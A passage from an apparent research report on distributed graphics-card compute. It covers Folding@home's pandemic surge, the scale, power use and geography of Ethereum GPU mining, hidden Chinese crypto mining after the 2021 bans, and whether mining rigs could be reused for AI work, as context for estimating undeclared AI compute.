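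Later experiments supported the prediction that the spike opens wide. According to Folding@home's *Experimental confirmation of spike dynamics*, Maxwell Zimmerman, the paper's lead author, helped the company Generate Bio design an antibody against one of the hidden surfaces. Images showed the spike wide open with the antibody attached. This is direct physical evidence, although it comes from the scientist who made the prediction. It also doesn't show how often the spike opens this far without an antibody holding it there.

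The other main result was a list of more than 50 "cryptic" pockets, hollows that appear only when a protein moves and that a drug might fill. The paper's table adds up to 52, with 43 in SARS-CoV-2 proteins and nine in human ones. Two are in the virus's main protease, an enzyme that cuts a long protein chain into working parts. Another, in a protein called Nsp16, also occurs in the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, so one drug might work against several coronaviruses. Folding@home also joined COVID Moonshot, an open collaboration to develop a patent-free drug against the main protease. By the end of 2020, the collaboration was starting tests in animals.

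### Too many volunteers for the servers

People joined faster than the organisers could give them work. About two weeks after the project turned to the coronavirus, Bowman noticed an unusual load on the servers and thought there was a bug, he told Wondwossen. Hackaday's *Behind the scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) reports that demand had risen about twentyfold. The team compared the surge to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with requests until it fails, except that these requests came from supporters. A forum moderator complained that each time the team doubled its servers, the number of donors quadrupled.

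As an invented example, suppose a million machines each return a 20-megabyte result every six hours. The servers would receive 46 results a second, or about 80 terabytes a day. They would have to check and store all of it, and send out a new work unit for every result.

The shortage left much of the new hardware idle. In two threads on the project's forum, *COVID-19* and *out of work?????*, volunteers wrote that their machines had received no work for one or two days. On 31 March the servers had still not caught up with demand. A device counted as active for 50 days after returning a work unit, so the exaflop that the project announced on 25 March must have included idle machines.

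Specialists also had to prepare the simulations, so more servers would not have solved the whole problem. Zimmerman and colleagues started from a known structure of each protein, or built a model where parts were missing, and placed it in a virtual box of water. They then removed unnatural strains and let the system settle for a nanosecond before the main simulations began. Specialists also had to interpret the results, which were now coming back in days instead of weeks or months.

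The team could not simply buy more servers, because most of its research grants did not allow spending on equipment. An emergency grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for some, and companies helped with many of the others. Folding@home thanks Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco, VMware, the antivirus firm Avast and the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips for help with servers. Pure Storage, Seagate and Micron provided storage. Particle physicists from CERN and elsewhere helped manage the data, and Washington University's IT office helped run the servers.

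The computers were spread around the world, but every work unit passed through this central equipment. A group running a similar pool in secret could not have asked for such help publicly, so it would have needed its own servers and specialists from the start.

### What the surge owed to the pandemic

Folding@home had been open to volunteers since 2000, so COVID-19 must explain most of the sudden growth. Bowman told Wondwossen that people were glad to be able to act when so many felt helpless. Merritt quotes a supporter who said taking part had improved their mental state.

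Lockdown also freed hardware. Strait reports that Washington University installed the software on many campus desktops left unused while staff and students worked from home. When football matches stopped, the Spanish league La Liga ran protein simulations on a supercomputer it had used to catch illegal broadcasts. CERN also contributed computers. Merritt mentions a version of the software for large clusters, which let companies and supercomputing centres donate spare capacity. None of these accounts gives the share of the pool that came from institutions, so we can't assume that private individuals owned all 280,000 cards.

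Publicity may have mattered as much as the emergency. Press coverage had brought SETI@home a million participants without any crisis, but that took about a year, whereas Folding@home passed a million devices in less than three months. Some of the newcomers may have come from SETI@home's 140,000 active computers, which ran out of work in March 2020. At least one reader of Hackaday's article said they were switching. Even if all 140,000 had moved, they would have been only a small part of the growth.

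Rosetta@home, another protein project, also worked on the coronavirus, but it had only about 55,000 active computers in September 2020. This suggests that a good cause and a lockdown were not enough to attract volunteers on Folding@home's scale, although the comparison is rough because the count came several months after Folding@home's peak. Folding@home had the advantages of an exaflop milestone to announce and enthusiastic support from computer hardware websites. Shilov's employer, AnandTech, ran a team that competed against one from its sister site, Tom's Hardware.

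The effect of the disease is hard to separate from that of the lockdowns, because in Europe and North America they arrived within a few weeks of each other. The organisers could not have produced either. The episode is good evidence that hundreds of thousands of people will lend their graphics cards, at short notice and without pay, to a cause they believe in. It is much weaker evidence about projects with less popular aims, and little evidence of how long people will stay.

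### The decline

By March 2023 Folding@home had fallen to about 30 petaflops, supplied by some 44,000 processors. On 31 October 2025 its total was 24.8 x86 petaflops, or 12.9 native petaflops. The x86 total was about 1 per cent of the April 2020 figure, and equivalent to about 7,000 graphics cards at the 3.53 trillion FLOP/s per card that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed.

The project also lost volunteers who had joined before the pandemic. Its capacity had passed 100 petaflops before Bowman took over in 2019, but by 2025 it was only about a quarter of what it had been in the best years before the coronavirus, even though graphics cards had become much faster. Cost was probably one reason. A reader of Hackaday's article described contributing heavily in the past, stopping when the electricity bills grew too high, and starting again in 2020 because of the appeal. Someone who returns for an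 emergency has little reason to keep paying those bills after it ends.

12.9 petaflops is the rated 16-bit speed of 13 H100s, fewer than the draft treaty would allow at a single undeclared site. Protein simulation needs higher numerical precision, at which an H100 is much slower, so replacing the volunteers' hardware would take considerably more than 13.

The project is still running. Bowman now leads it from the University of Pennsylvania, and its developers released a new version of the software in July 2026. Its researchers use protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, as starting points for new simulations.

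## Ethereum mining on graphics cards, 2015 to 2022

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly without a central authority. Its currency, ether, is second to Bitcoin in total value. From its launch on 30 July 2015 until 15 September 2022, Ethereum used proof of work to decide who could add the next block, or batch of transactions. Computers competed to guess a number, and the owner of the winning machine received new ether. By 2022 this reward had probably attracted 12 to 20 million graphics cards, at least 40 times as many as Folding@home had at its peak.

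### How the guessing worked

Ethereum's mining algorithm, Ethash, required every card to keep a large table in its memory. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the table started at about 1.07 gigabytes and grew by 8.4 megabytes every 30,000 blocks, or four to five days. f2pool's *PoW Round Up* (2022) lists the last proof-of-work block as number 15,537,393. By then, after 517 increases, the table filled 5.4 gigabytes. Each card computed the table from a much smaller cache that anyone could derive from the block number, so nobody had to download the table.

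A card made one guess as follows:

1. It took a short fingerprint of the proposed block, added a number of its own choice (the nonce), and put both through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random.
2. That number determined which 128-byte row of the table the card read first.
3. The card mixed the row into its result, and the mixture determined which row came next. It did this 64 times.
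4. It hashed the final mixture. If the outcome was below a threshold, the card had won the block. If not, it tried another nonce.

Each guess therefore required reading 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The RTX 3080, a fast Nvidia gaming card from 2020, made about 94 million guesses per second in tests for Tom's Hardware's *Best Mining GPUs Benchmarked and Ranked* (2021). At that rate it read about 770 gigabytes per second, which is close to the maximum speed of its memory.

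Ethereum's designers wanted memory to be the bottleneck in mining. According to *Mining algorithms*, a page on Ethereum's website, manufacturers had already spent billions on improving memory, so a chip built only for mining, called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), would have little room to do better. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal for a replacement algorithm, estimates that an ASIC could be about twice as efficient as a graphics card on Ethash, Ethereum's algorithm, but 1,000 times as efficient on Bitcoin's. Graphics cards are therefore useless for mining Bitcoin. In *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin*, Alexander Neumueller of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that an RTX 3090, one of the top cards of its generation, would need about two weeks to earn one cent from Bitcoin.

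Anyone could check a winning guess almost instantly by recomputing only the 64 rows it used, so Ethereum, unlike BOINC, did not need duplicate runs to verify results.

The network adjusted the threshold so that a new block appeared about every 13 seconds. When more cards joined and blocks came faster, it made the threshold harder to meet. Difficulty is the average number of guesses it takes to win a block. With the whole network making 900 TH/s (900 trillion guesses per second), the difficulty was about 900 × 10^12 × 13, or 1.2 × 10^16. A single RTX 3080 would have won a block about once every four years.

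Few owners wanted to wait four years for a payment, so most joined a mining pool, a service that combines its members' guesses and splits the rewards. The pool gives its members a much easier threshold than the network's. A guess that meets only the easier threshold does not win a block, but it proves that the member has been working. If one guess in four billion meets it, an RTX 3080 finds such a guess about every 43 seconds, and a card half as fast finds one about every 85 seconds. When any member wins a block, the pool keeps a fee and divides the rest in proportion to how many of these guesses each member has submitted.

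Mining required very little network traffic. The service sent out a new fingerprint about every 13 seconds, each member sent back a few short messages, and the cards did not communicate with one another. Miners leaving did even less harm than volunteers leaving did in volunteer computing, because they left no half-finished work for anyone to replace.

### Counting the cards

Nobody had a register of the cards, so every estimate divides the total hashrate by an assumed speed per card. Neumueller gives a total of 906 TH/s for 8 September 2022, a week before the Merge, Ethereum's switch away from proof of work. *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) gives 874 TH/s for 6 September. Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* (2022) gives about 850 TH/s, down from as much as 1,000 TH/s earlier in the year.

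*Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) calculates that 900 TH/s is equivalent to about 9.5 million RTX 3080s. This is close to the minimum number of cards, because few were faster. Many miners used older and slower models, so the article estimates that the real number was nearer 20 million, an average of 45 million guesses per second (45 MH/s) per card.

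The average is plausible. The 30 cards in the 2021 tests have a mean speed of 48 MH/s, so about 19 million cards would reach 900 TH/s if every model were equally common. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2022) cites figures on the real mix from HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines. In November 2021, AMD's RX 580, an old card that manages 29 MH/s, made up about 15 per cent of the cards, and Nvidia's much newer RTX 3070, at 61 MH/s, made up about 9 per cent. Some older cards were probably still mining at the time of the Merge, because at September 2022 prices an RX 580 still earned about twice the cost of its electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

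ASICs' share of the network is a bigger uncertainty. One Innosilicon machine was supposed to reach 500 MH/s, as much as eleven average cards. *EIP-1057* states that as much as 40 per cent of the network "may now be secured by ASICs". The proposal predates the 2021 boom and was meant to shut ASICs out, which was a reason to emphasise them. BIT Mining, a listed company, used ASICs for Ethereum, but nobody seems to have measured their share of the whole network. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance looked for a study of the manufacturers' market shares and found none.

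The table shows how many million cards would produce 900 TH/s under different assumptions.

| Average speed per card | No ASICs | ASICs supply 20% | ASICs supply 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 MH/s (all RTX 3080s) | 9.6 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 61 MH/s (all RTX 3070s) | 14.8 | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| 45 MH/s (a mix of old and new) | 20.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

The bottom row is the most realistic and gives the range of 12 to 20 million cards. One tracker's figures, cited in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (dshr, 2022), imply 14.6 million "RTX 3070 equivalents". This is the same hashrate in another unit, so it does not confirm the number of physical cards.

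Sales figures are a separate check, but they conflict. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) reports an estimate by Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards that quarter, 25% of all those shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bitpro that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on cards in 18 months. That would buy about 14 million cards at $1,056 each, the average price for 2021 in TechRadar's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in just over one year*. This is over three times as many as miners and speculators would have bought in 18 months at the rate Jon Peddie Research estimated.

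The network's hashrate grew from 611 to about 1,000 TH/s between May 2021 and the spring of 2022, which suggests that the lower rate did not last. If RTX 3070s had supplied all the growth, miners would have added more than six million of them in about a year, over twice Jon Peddie's rate. ASICs may account for some of the difference.

### Power

Kyle McDonald, an artist and programmer, estimated the network's electricity use from its hashrate. He divided the hashrate by the number of guesses a typical card makes per joule, then corrected for overheads and losses. In September 2022 a typical card made 0.48 million guesses per joule, so 900 TH/s required 1.88 gigawatts. He added 3 per cent for the rest of the computer, 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads at the site, and 6 per cent for losses on the grid, and assumed that power supplies were 90 per cent efficient. These corrections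 raise the total by a third, to 2.5 gigawatts.

McDonald estimated that Ethereum mining's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022, with a range from 2.3 to 4.6. Neumueller, at Cambridge, estimated 2.44 gigawatts for 14 September, the last full day of mining. The estimates differ mostly because they are for different dates. For 14 September, McDonald's method gives 21.42 terawatt-hours a year and Cambridge's gives 21.41.

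The close agreement between McDonald's and Cambridge's estimates is limited confirmation, because both started from the public hashrate and Cambridge used McDonald's corrections for power supplies and computer parts. To estimate the cards' efficiency, McDonald fitted a trend to more than 500 benchmarks, while Cambridge took an equal mix of all the models that would be profitable at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Harper and Vera used business data from Luxor, a mining company. Their average of 2.55 joules per million guesses gives 2.2 gigawatts at 874 TH/s, apparently excluding power for cooling.

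The economist Alex de Vries, on his website Digiconomist, estimated 78 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times as much. He assumes that miners' costs are 60 per cent of their revenue. This probably overstates consumption after a boom, when new cards are too scarce for miners to turn extra revenue into extra computing straight away.

The power estimates also fit the card count. The median card in McDonald's benchmarks draws 109 watts, or about 137 with Cambridge's corrections. At 137 watts each, 2.44 gigawatts would run about 18 million cards.

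### Rigs, farms and bedrooms

The mining pool Nanopool published the hashrate of each "worker", which normally means one computer. McDonald collected data on about 69,000 active workers a day on several days in October and November 2021. Workers below 100 MH/s, mostly computers with a single card, made up 31 per cent of the total but supplied only 3 per cent of the hashrate. Those between 100 and 350 MH/s supplied 22 per cent, and those above 350 MH/s supplied 74 per cent. Gamers who mined on the card they already owned were common, but the network's hashrate would have fallen only slightly if they had all stopped.

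Most of the hashrate came from mining rigs, cheap computers with several cards that their owners built only to mine. McDonald found a broad peak in the data around 550 MH/s and interpreted it as rigs with six cards. Six cards would have to average 92 MH/s each to reach that, which is almost the speed of an RTX 3080. Some of these rigs probably held more cards of slower models, since nine RTX 3070s, for example, would also reach 550 MH/s.

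Rig owners spent as little as possible on everything except the cards. CoinMarketCap describes custom-built machines with six or more high-end cards and "little attention on the other components". A weak processor and little main memory were enough because the cards did all the guessing. McDonald estimates that these other parts could draw as little as 20 watts. A typical rig used about 750 watts in total.

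An ordinary PC does not have room for six graphics cards, so builders mounted them on a frame and connected them to the motherboard with riser cables. A riser typically uses one data lane, compared with 16 for the card in a gaming PC. This did not slow mining, because the table stayed in the card's own memory and only short messages crossed the cable. The narrow link would seriously slow work in which the cards have to exchange a lot of data.

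The rigs' owners are harder to describe, because one person can run a thousand workers. In the Nanopool data, one worker's name seems to give its row and section in a large hall. Hive Blockchain, a Canadian company, had 6.5 TH/s of Ethereum mining capacity. That would take between 70,000 and 140,000 cards, but was only 0.7 per cent of the network's capacity. Hut 8, another mining company, spent $30 million in 2021 on cards that provided 1.6 TH/s and drew about 4 megawatts. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) reports that small-scale and individual miners made up most of the network, but gives no breakdown.

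About 6,000 workers a day had names that identified their hardware, and they averaged 400 MH/s each. If workers across the whole network had the same average, it contained roughly 2.3 million computers. Large farms were less likely to reveal their hardware this way, so the sample may overrepresent small ones.

### What drew the cards in

Ether's price rose steeply in October and November 2020, and many people started mining with cards from ordinary shops. In tests by Tom's Hardware in February 2021, an RTX 3080 drew 234 watts, or 5.6 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost $0.56 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The card earned $11.40 worth of ether a day, leaving a profit of $10.84. A buyer who paid $1,593 for it on eBay would have recovered the money in 147 days if the daily profit stayed the same.

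Electricity cost only about 5 per cent of the revenue. Even at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a high household rate, the card would have earned almost $10 a day after electricity. People could therefore mine profitably at home in most of the world, which helps to explain why so much of the hardware was scattered.

The network did not pay out more ether when more cards joined, so each new card reduced the others' share. Just before the Merge, an RTX 3080 grossed about $2.30 a day. It made a daily profit of $1.74 with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but at 30 cents the profit would have been only about $0.60. Miners across the network were then earning a total of about $20 million a day, according to The Block.

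Mining income also drove up the price of cards. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, in the journal Applied Finance Letters, sets out a simple model in which miners keep bidding for a card until its price equals the income they expect from it:

price of card = a × H × E

H is the card's hashrate, E is the price of ether, and a is the amount of ether the card earns per unit of hashrate. If the price of ether doubles, the price of the card doubles too. The model leaves out electricity, which was a small cost in early 2021.

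The eBay prices from February 2021 fit this pattern. The cards ranged from $271 to $2,379, yet mining would have recovered the purchase price of 27 of the 30 in 96 to 150 days. Buyers were evidently pricing cards by how much they could mine. The latest models often sold for twice the manufacturer's recommended price. TechRadar reports that the average card cost about three times as much in 2021 as in 2019, though demand from gamers and a global chip shortage contributed to the rise.

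Nvidia tried to keep some cards for gamers by selling "Lite Hash Rate" versions that mined at about half speed. Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining* reports that newer mining software raised this to around 70 per cent of full speed, and that Nvidia then undid part of the gain with driver updates. Older drivers usually mined faster, so owners had a reason not to update. Nvidia also sold cards for mining, but McDonald calculates that its reported $526 million in sales of these cards would account for only 28 TH/s, about 3 per cent of the network's final hash rate.

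### What outsiders could see

Each block recorded its difficulty and the time it appeared, so anyone could estimate the total hashrate, the number of guesses per second, by dividing the difficulty by the average time between blocks. If the difficulty was 1.2 × 10^16 and blocks came every 13 seconds, the hashrate was about 920 TH/s. Published figures varied slightly between websites, with CoinWarz, for example, 5 to 8 per cent above Etherscan from mid-2019 onwards.

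This was possible only because mining difficulty is public on a proof-of-work network. A group that trained an AI model on the same cards would leave no such record.

The blockchain did not record where the cards were, so McDonald looked for clues in a short text field that whoever submits a block can fill in. Some mining pools used it to name the server that had received the winning guess, such as "ethermine-europe-west3". Miners usually connect to a nearby server, so the name suggests their region. McDonald assigned 42 per cent of all blocks to a region this way and another 48 per cent from what was known about each mining pool's customers, leaving 10 per cent that could have come from anywhere.

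The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used a similar method for its estimate because it had no map of Ethereum mining like the one it kept for Bitcoin. Its *Methodology* warns that a server may not be in the same place as the miner. The Centre also had to divide regions as large as "Asia" among countries, and for the later years it assumed that Ethereum miners were distributed like Bitcoin miners. None of this evidence identifies the particular buildings where miners operated.

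McDonald also examined internet address lookups for 46 mining servers. In May 2021, 40 per cent of them came from China and 15 per cent from the United States. These shares are a poor guide to hashrate, because a farm with a thousand rigs might make no more lookups than a single gamer.

### China's bans in 2021

The Chinese government began cracking down on mining in May 2021. According to Forkast (2022), a blanket ban followed in September. China accounted for two-thirds of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2020, according to Fortune (2021).

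Bitcoin's hashrate fell by 71 per cent from its peak before the ban to its low on 27 June. Daily Bitcoin figures vary by chance, and on a seven-day average the fall was 53 per cent. Ethereum's hashrate fell by only 25 per cent, from 611 to 455 TH/s, which is equivalent to about 3.5 million cards going offline at 45 MH/s per card. By the end of the year, Bitcoin's hashrate had almost recovered and Ethereum's was well above its old level.

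Neumueller suggests that Ethereum mining was less concentrated in China. Alternatively, more of its miners may have stayed and kept mining, since a six-card rig is easier to hide than a hall full of Bitcoin machines. Both explanations fit the total hashrate. McDonald noticed that F2Pool's share of Ethereum mining jumped from about 8 to nearly 25 per cent after the September ban, and thought that large farms might have moved abroad. But miners switching to F2Pool without moving would have produced the same jump.

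The evidence for Bitcoin is better. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) uses location data from four mining pools, which can see their customers' IP addresses. China's share of the world's hashrate was 34 per cent in June 2021, according to CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). It fell to zero in July and August, rose to 22 per cent in September, and was 21 per cent in January 2022, the second-largest share after the United States.

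Cambridge concluded that a large underground industry had formed, with miners hiding by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a single month, so Cambridge thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, and at first disguised their location with foreign proxy servers or virtual private networks (VPNs). They would have reappeared in the data when they grew more confident and went back to proxies inside China, which are faster.

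The figure of 21 per cent is uncertain. Compass Mining's *21% of Bitcoin's Hashrate Resides in China, Cambridge Says* points out that by the end the data came from only three mining pools, that together had about a third of the network, and that miners can easily fake an internet address. Compass sells mining services, but Cambridge also acknowledges the problem of faked addresses. Its map showed 3 per cent of Bitcoin mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although it knew of no significant mining in either country. The true Chinese share could have been higher, because miners in China had the strongest reason to fake their location.

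If the estimate is roughly right, hidden miners in China were making about 40 × 10^18 guesses per second in January 2022. At the efficiency Tom's Hardware gave for good Bitcoin machines in 2021, 25 TH/s per kilowatt, their machines would have drawn about 1.6 gigawatts. That is as much as 160 data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, at the 10 megawatts per site that Koopmanschap and Barten give. The miners were still running seven months after the crackdown began, although a powerful state wanted them gone. Unlike the machines in a hidden AI training run, however, each mining machine could work alone, wherever its owner found cheap power.

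## What became of the mining cards after September 2022

On 15 September 2022 the owners of 12 to 20 million graphics cards lost the mining income they had bought the cards to earn. Only a small share of the cards seem to have been switched to AI work, although conditions for the switch were very good. The cards still worked, and eleven weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush for AI hardware.

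### Where the hashrate went

Many miners planned to switch to other coins. Ethereum Classic, which split off from Ethereum in 2016 and kept proof of work, uses almost the same algorithm, so switching took only a few minutes. Ravencoin and Ergo also suited graphics cards, and some miners intended to keep a copy of the old network running under the name EthereumPoW. But The Block reports that the leading alternatives together paid miners just over $1 million a day, about a twentieth of what Ethereum had paid.

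Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor estimated that only about 100 TH/s, roughly a ninth of Ethereum's hashrate, could move to other coins. At 45 MH/s per card, that is 2.2 million cards. A rough calculation supports his estimate. An RTX 3080 uses $0.56 of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so $1 million a day would power 1.8 million of them, with a combined hashrate of about 170 TH/s. The other coins already had miners, and few people mine just to break even, so there was room for perhaps 100 TH/s of newcomers. The result depends heavily on the price of electricity. Vera thought miners would need to pay less than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to compete, and at 3 cents the same money would power six million cards.

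The mining pool 2Miners was more hopeful and expected rewards to fall to about a fifth of their previous level. Mark D'Aria, who heads the used graphics card dealer Bitpro, thought most small miners had no idea how much they depended on Ethereum. He told The Block that mining channels on YouTube and hardware manufacturers had little incentive to tell them.

The first day was worse than 2Miners had expected. According to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022), Ethereum Classic's hashrate rose by as much as 280 per cent in 24 hours. Rewards fell from about 58 cents to just over 1 cent on Ethereum Classic, and from $1.77 to about 4 cents on Ravencoin. The extra competition explains only part of the fall in rewards, because a 280 per cent rise in hashrate cuts each miner's share to about a quarter. The reward figures may be profits after electricity, or may come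 from a few unusually bad hours. Vera wrote that even the newest cards lost money on Ethereum Classic with power at less than 3 cents.

Graphics cards supplied only part of Ethereum Classic's new hashrate, because Ethereum's ASICs could also switch to it. Josh Olszewicz of the fund manager Valkyrie said in Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* that the ASICs had begun switching before the Merge, and he thought graphics cards could not compete with them there. Ethereum Classic's hashrate is therefore a poor guide to how many cards kept mining.

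Vera estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of miners shut down immediately. If they owned a proportional share of the hardware, between 2.4 and 6 million cards stopped within a day. The others kept mining, although most must have been losing money. Some were probably betting that the smaller coins would rise in value.

A few companies with cheap power were still mining six months later. The best-documented is Hive Blockchain, which changed its name to HIVE Digital Technologies in 2023. Its chief executive said that in late 2022 it had been "repurposing our GPUs to mine Bitcoin", according to Forkast's *Crypto miner Hive Blockchain posts wider losses, cites Ethereum Merge*. Graphics cards are hopeless at mining Bitcoin, so the statement makes no sense if taken literally. In its report for the year to March 2023, HIVE Digital Technologies (2023) attributes 296 PH/s of Bitcoin mining capacity (1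 PH/s is 1,000 TH/s) to 6.5 megawatts of graphics cards at Boden in Sweden, and 553 PH/s to 21 megawatts of Bitcoin ASICs at the same site. Those figures would make the cards 1.7 times as efficient as the ASICs, which are designed to mine Bitcoin.

The cards probably mined other coins through a service that paid in Bitcoin, with HIVE converting the income into an equivalent hashrate. If so, the cards were earning about 70 per cent more per megawatt than the site's ASICs. Mining on graphics cards had survived on a small scale in places where electricity was very cheap.

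### Selling the cards or keeping them

Just before the Merge, Vera valued the cards in miners' hands at about $7.9 billion, and D'Aria valued them at $10 billion to $20 billion. Divided among 12 to 20 million cards, Vera's total is $400 to $660 per card. D'Aria expected used prices to keep falling by 5 to 10 per cent a week "for quite a while". Ten weeks at that rate would cut prices by 40 to 65 per cent. As a dealer, D'Aria stood to gain if miners sold early and cheaply, but prices had already been falling at that rate for some months.

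Falling prices gave owners a reason to sell quickly, but some decided to wait. One hobbyist told The Block that if mining Ethereum Classic wasn't profitable, the rigs would stay switched off until conditions improved. Another planned to sell during the next boom.

Nobody seems to have tracked how many cards miners sold, stored or scrapped. Most of the cards they sold probably went to gamers. A card in a gaming PC has more main memory available and a faster connection to the rest of the computer than it had in a mining rig, so resale may have made individual cards more useful for AI. But resale also split up cards that had been in one building under one owner, which made them harder to bring together again.

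### Why a mining rig is a poor AI machine

The faster a card could read a table of at most 5.4 gigabytes, the more it earned from mining. Miners had no reason to pay for anything else, so they left out several things that AI needs.

The cards' most obvious limitation was their small memory. A card with 6 gigabytes could mine Ethereum until mining ended, and two of the most common models, the RX 580 and the RTX 3070, usually had 8. Data-centre accelerators of the time had 40 or 80. But miners had favoured cards with fast memory, which also helps language models generate text.

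Many cards also lacked matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Such multiplications make up most of the computation in AI. The RX 580 has no matrix units and reaches about 6 trillion FLOP/s, while the RTX 3070 has them and reaches about 41 trillion with 16-bit numbers. One H100 is rated as fast as 24 RTX 3070s or about 160 RX 580s. Older cards have also lost software support. AMD, for example, dropped the RX 580 from its main software for AI and scientific computing.

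A riser cable's single data lane carries at most about 1 gigabyte per second, while a full 16-lane slot of the same generation carries about 16. If six cards each held a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged their changes at 16 bits, every card would have to move 28 gigabytes in and out at each step. That takes 28 seconds over one lane and less than two seconds over 16. The connection between rigs was usually slower still, since a common gigabit network port carries an eighth of a gigabyte per second.

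The host computer was another weak point. Aydin Kilic, HIVE's chief executive, told Blockworks that the company had to move its cards into sturdier servers with faster processors, more threads (tasks the processor can handle at once) and more storage (*Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*). An AI job has to load large files, prepare text or images and keep the cards supplied with data, while a mining rig's processor only had to pass on a short message every few seconds. A small miner could buy a new motherboard, processor and memory, but for a six-card rig, these parts might cost as much as the used cards were worth.

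Nvidia's mining-only cards were less useful for other work than the gaming models. The CMP 170HX contains the same type of chip as the A100, a data-centre accelerator that many AI companies used at the time. But it was little use for AI because Nvidia gave it only 8 gigabytes of memory and a slow connection to the host, and restricted some of the arithmetic that scientific and AI programs depend on. The mining-only cards supplied only about 3 per cent of Ethereum's hashrate, so they explain little of the overall result.

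Reliability was a further concern. Miners often ran their cards' memory faster than the manufacturer intended and accepted occasional errors, because a mining pool rejects wrong guesses. An undetected error while training an AI model, however, can spoil the model. Restoring the normal settings would not undo years of wear. Nvidia's driver licence also forbids the use of gaming cards in data centres except for blockchain work, which created a legal problem for companies.

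### A 7-billion-parameter model on one rig

How much these limits matter depends on the job. Suppose the owner of a rig with six RTX 3070s, each with 8 gigabytes of memory, wants to run a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small one by current standards. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 14 gigabytes, too much for any one card, but compressing them to 4 bits each lets them fit on one with a modest loss of quality.

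| Job | Memory needed | On the rig |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model at 4 bits | 3.5 GB, plus about 1 GB for the conversation | One copy per card |
| Run it at 16 bits | 14 GB, plus about 1 GB | One copy across three cards |
| Train a small add-on to the 4-bit model | 4.1 GB, plus intermediate results | One copy per card, with short texts |
| Fine-tune every parameter | 112 GB, plus intermediate results | Does not fit |

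Running the model is easy. With 4-bit parameters, each card can serve a different user without communicating with the others. With 16-bit parameters, three cards each hold a third of the layers. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), they read all 14 gigabytes of parameters, which takes about 31 milliseconds at the RTX 3070's memory speed, so the rig can produce about 30 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Each card passes only about 8 kilobytes per token to the next, so the single lane hardly slows them down.

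Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material. The usual method needs 16 bytes for every parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. For 7 billion parameters that is 112 gigabytes, and the rig has 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. A computer with more main memory could keep the rest there, but a rig commonly has only 4 or 8 gigabytes.

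Low-rank adaptation avoids this problem. The owner leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on of, say, 40 million new ones. These need only 0.64 gigabytes, so everything fits on one card. If each card processes 2,048 tokens per step at 30 per cent utilisation, the calculation takes about 7 seconds, or about 46 seconds with RX 580s. The cards then exchange their changes to the add-on, about 0.3 gigabytes for each card, which takes a third of a second even over one lane.

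So the rig can run a small model and adapt it to a new purpose, but it is an expensive way to do either. A single H100 has about four times the rated speed of the six cards combined and draws roughly half as much power as they do at full load. Anyone paying for electricity would want the newer chip, which helps explain why even capable mining cards found few customers in AI.

### How many cards were good enough

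The only published estimate of the reusable share comes from D'Aria's company, Bitpro Consulting. According to PC Gamer's *Cryptominers hope they can find a second life*, the company told Bloomberg in 2023 that 5 to 15 per cent of existing mining cards could be retooled for AI. If that share applies to the 12 to 20 million cards that mined Ethereum, between 600,000 and 3 million of them could be reused.

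PC Gamer's only explanation for the estimate is that AI work needs high-end cards. It gives no memory limit, list of models or definition of AI work. It is also unclear which cards the estimate counts, because miners had sold some of theirs by 2023. PC Gamer's example of a suitable card, the RTX 4090, went on sale four weeks after the Merge, so it never mined Ethereum. Bitpro bought and sold used cards in bulk and probably had a good idea of which models miners owned, so the estimate still deserves some weight as a dealer's judgement.

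As the rig above shows, the share of cards usable for AI work depends on what counts as AI work. If running a compressed 7-billion-parameter model counts, any RTX 3070 qualifies, and the share would be well above 15 per cent. If a card must be worth renting to a company that trains models, the share may be below 5 per cent. Bitpro was probably thinking of commercial use, so its estimate is not a limit on what a government could do if it had the cards and did not mind wasting electricity.

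### HIVE's 38,000 cards

HIVE had a better chance than almost any other miner. Blockworks reports that it owned about 38,000 Nvidia cards, including the A4000, A5000 and A6000, made for professional workstations, and the A40, made for data centres. These four models have 16 to 48 gigabytes of memory, and all have matrix units. HIVE also had its own buildings and staff, and paid only about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

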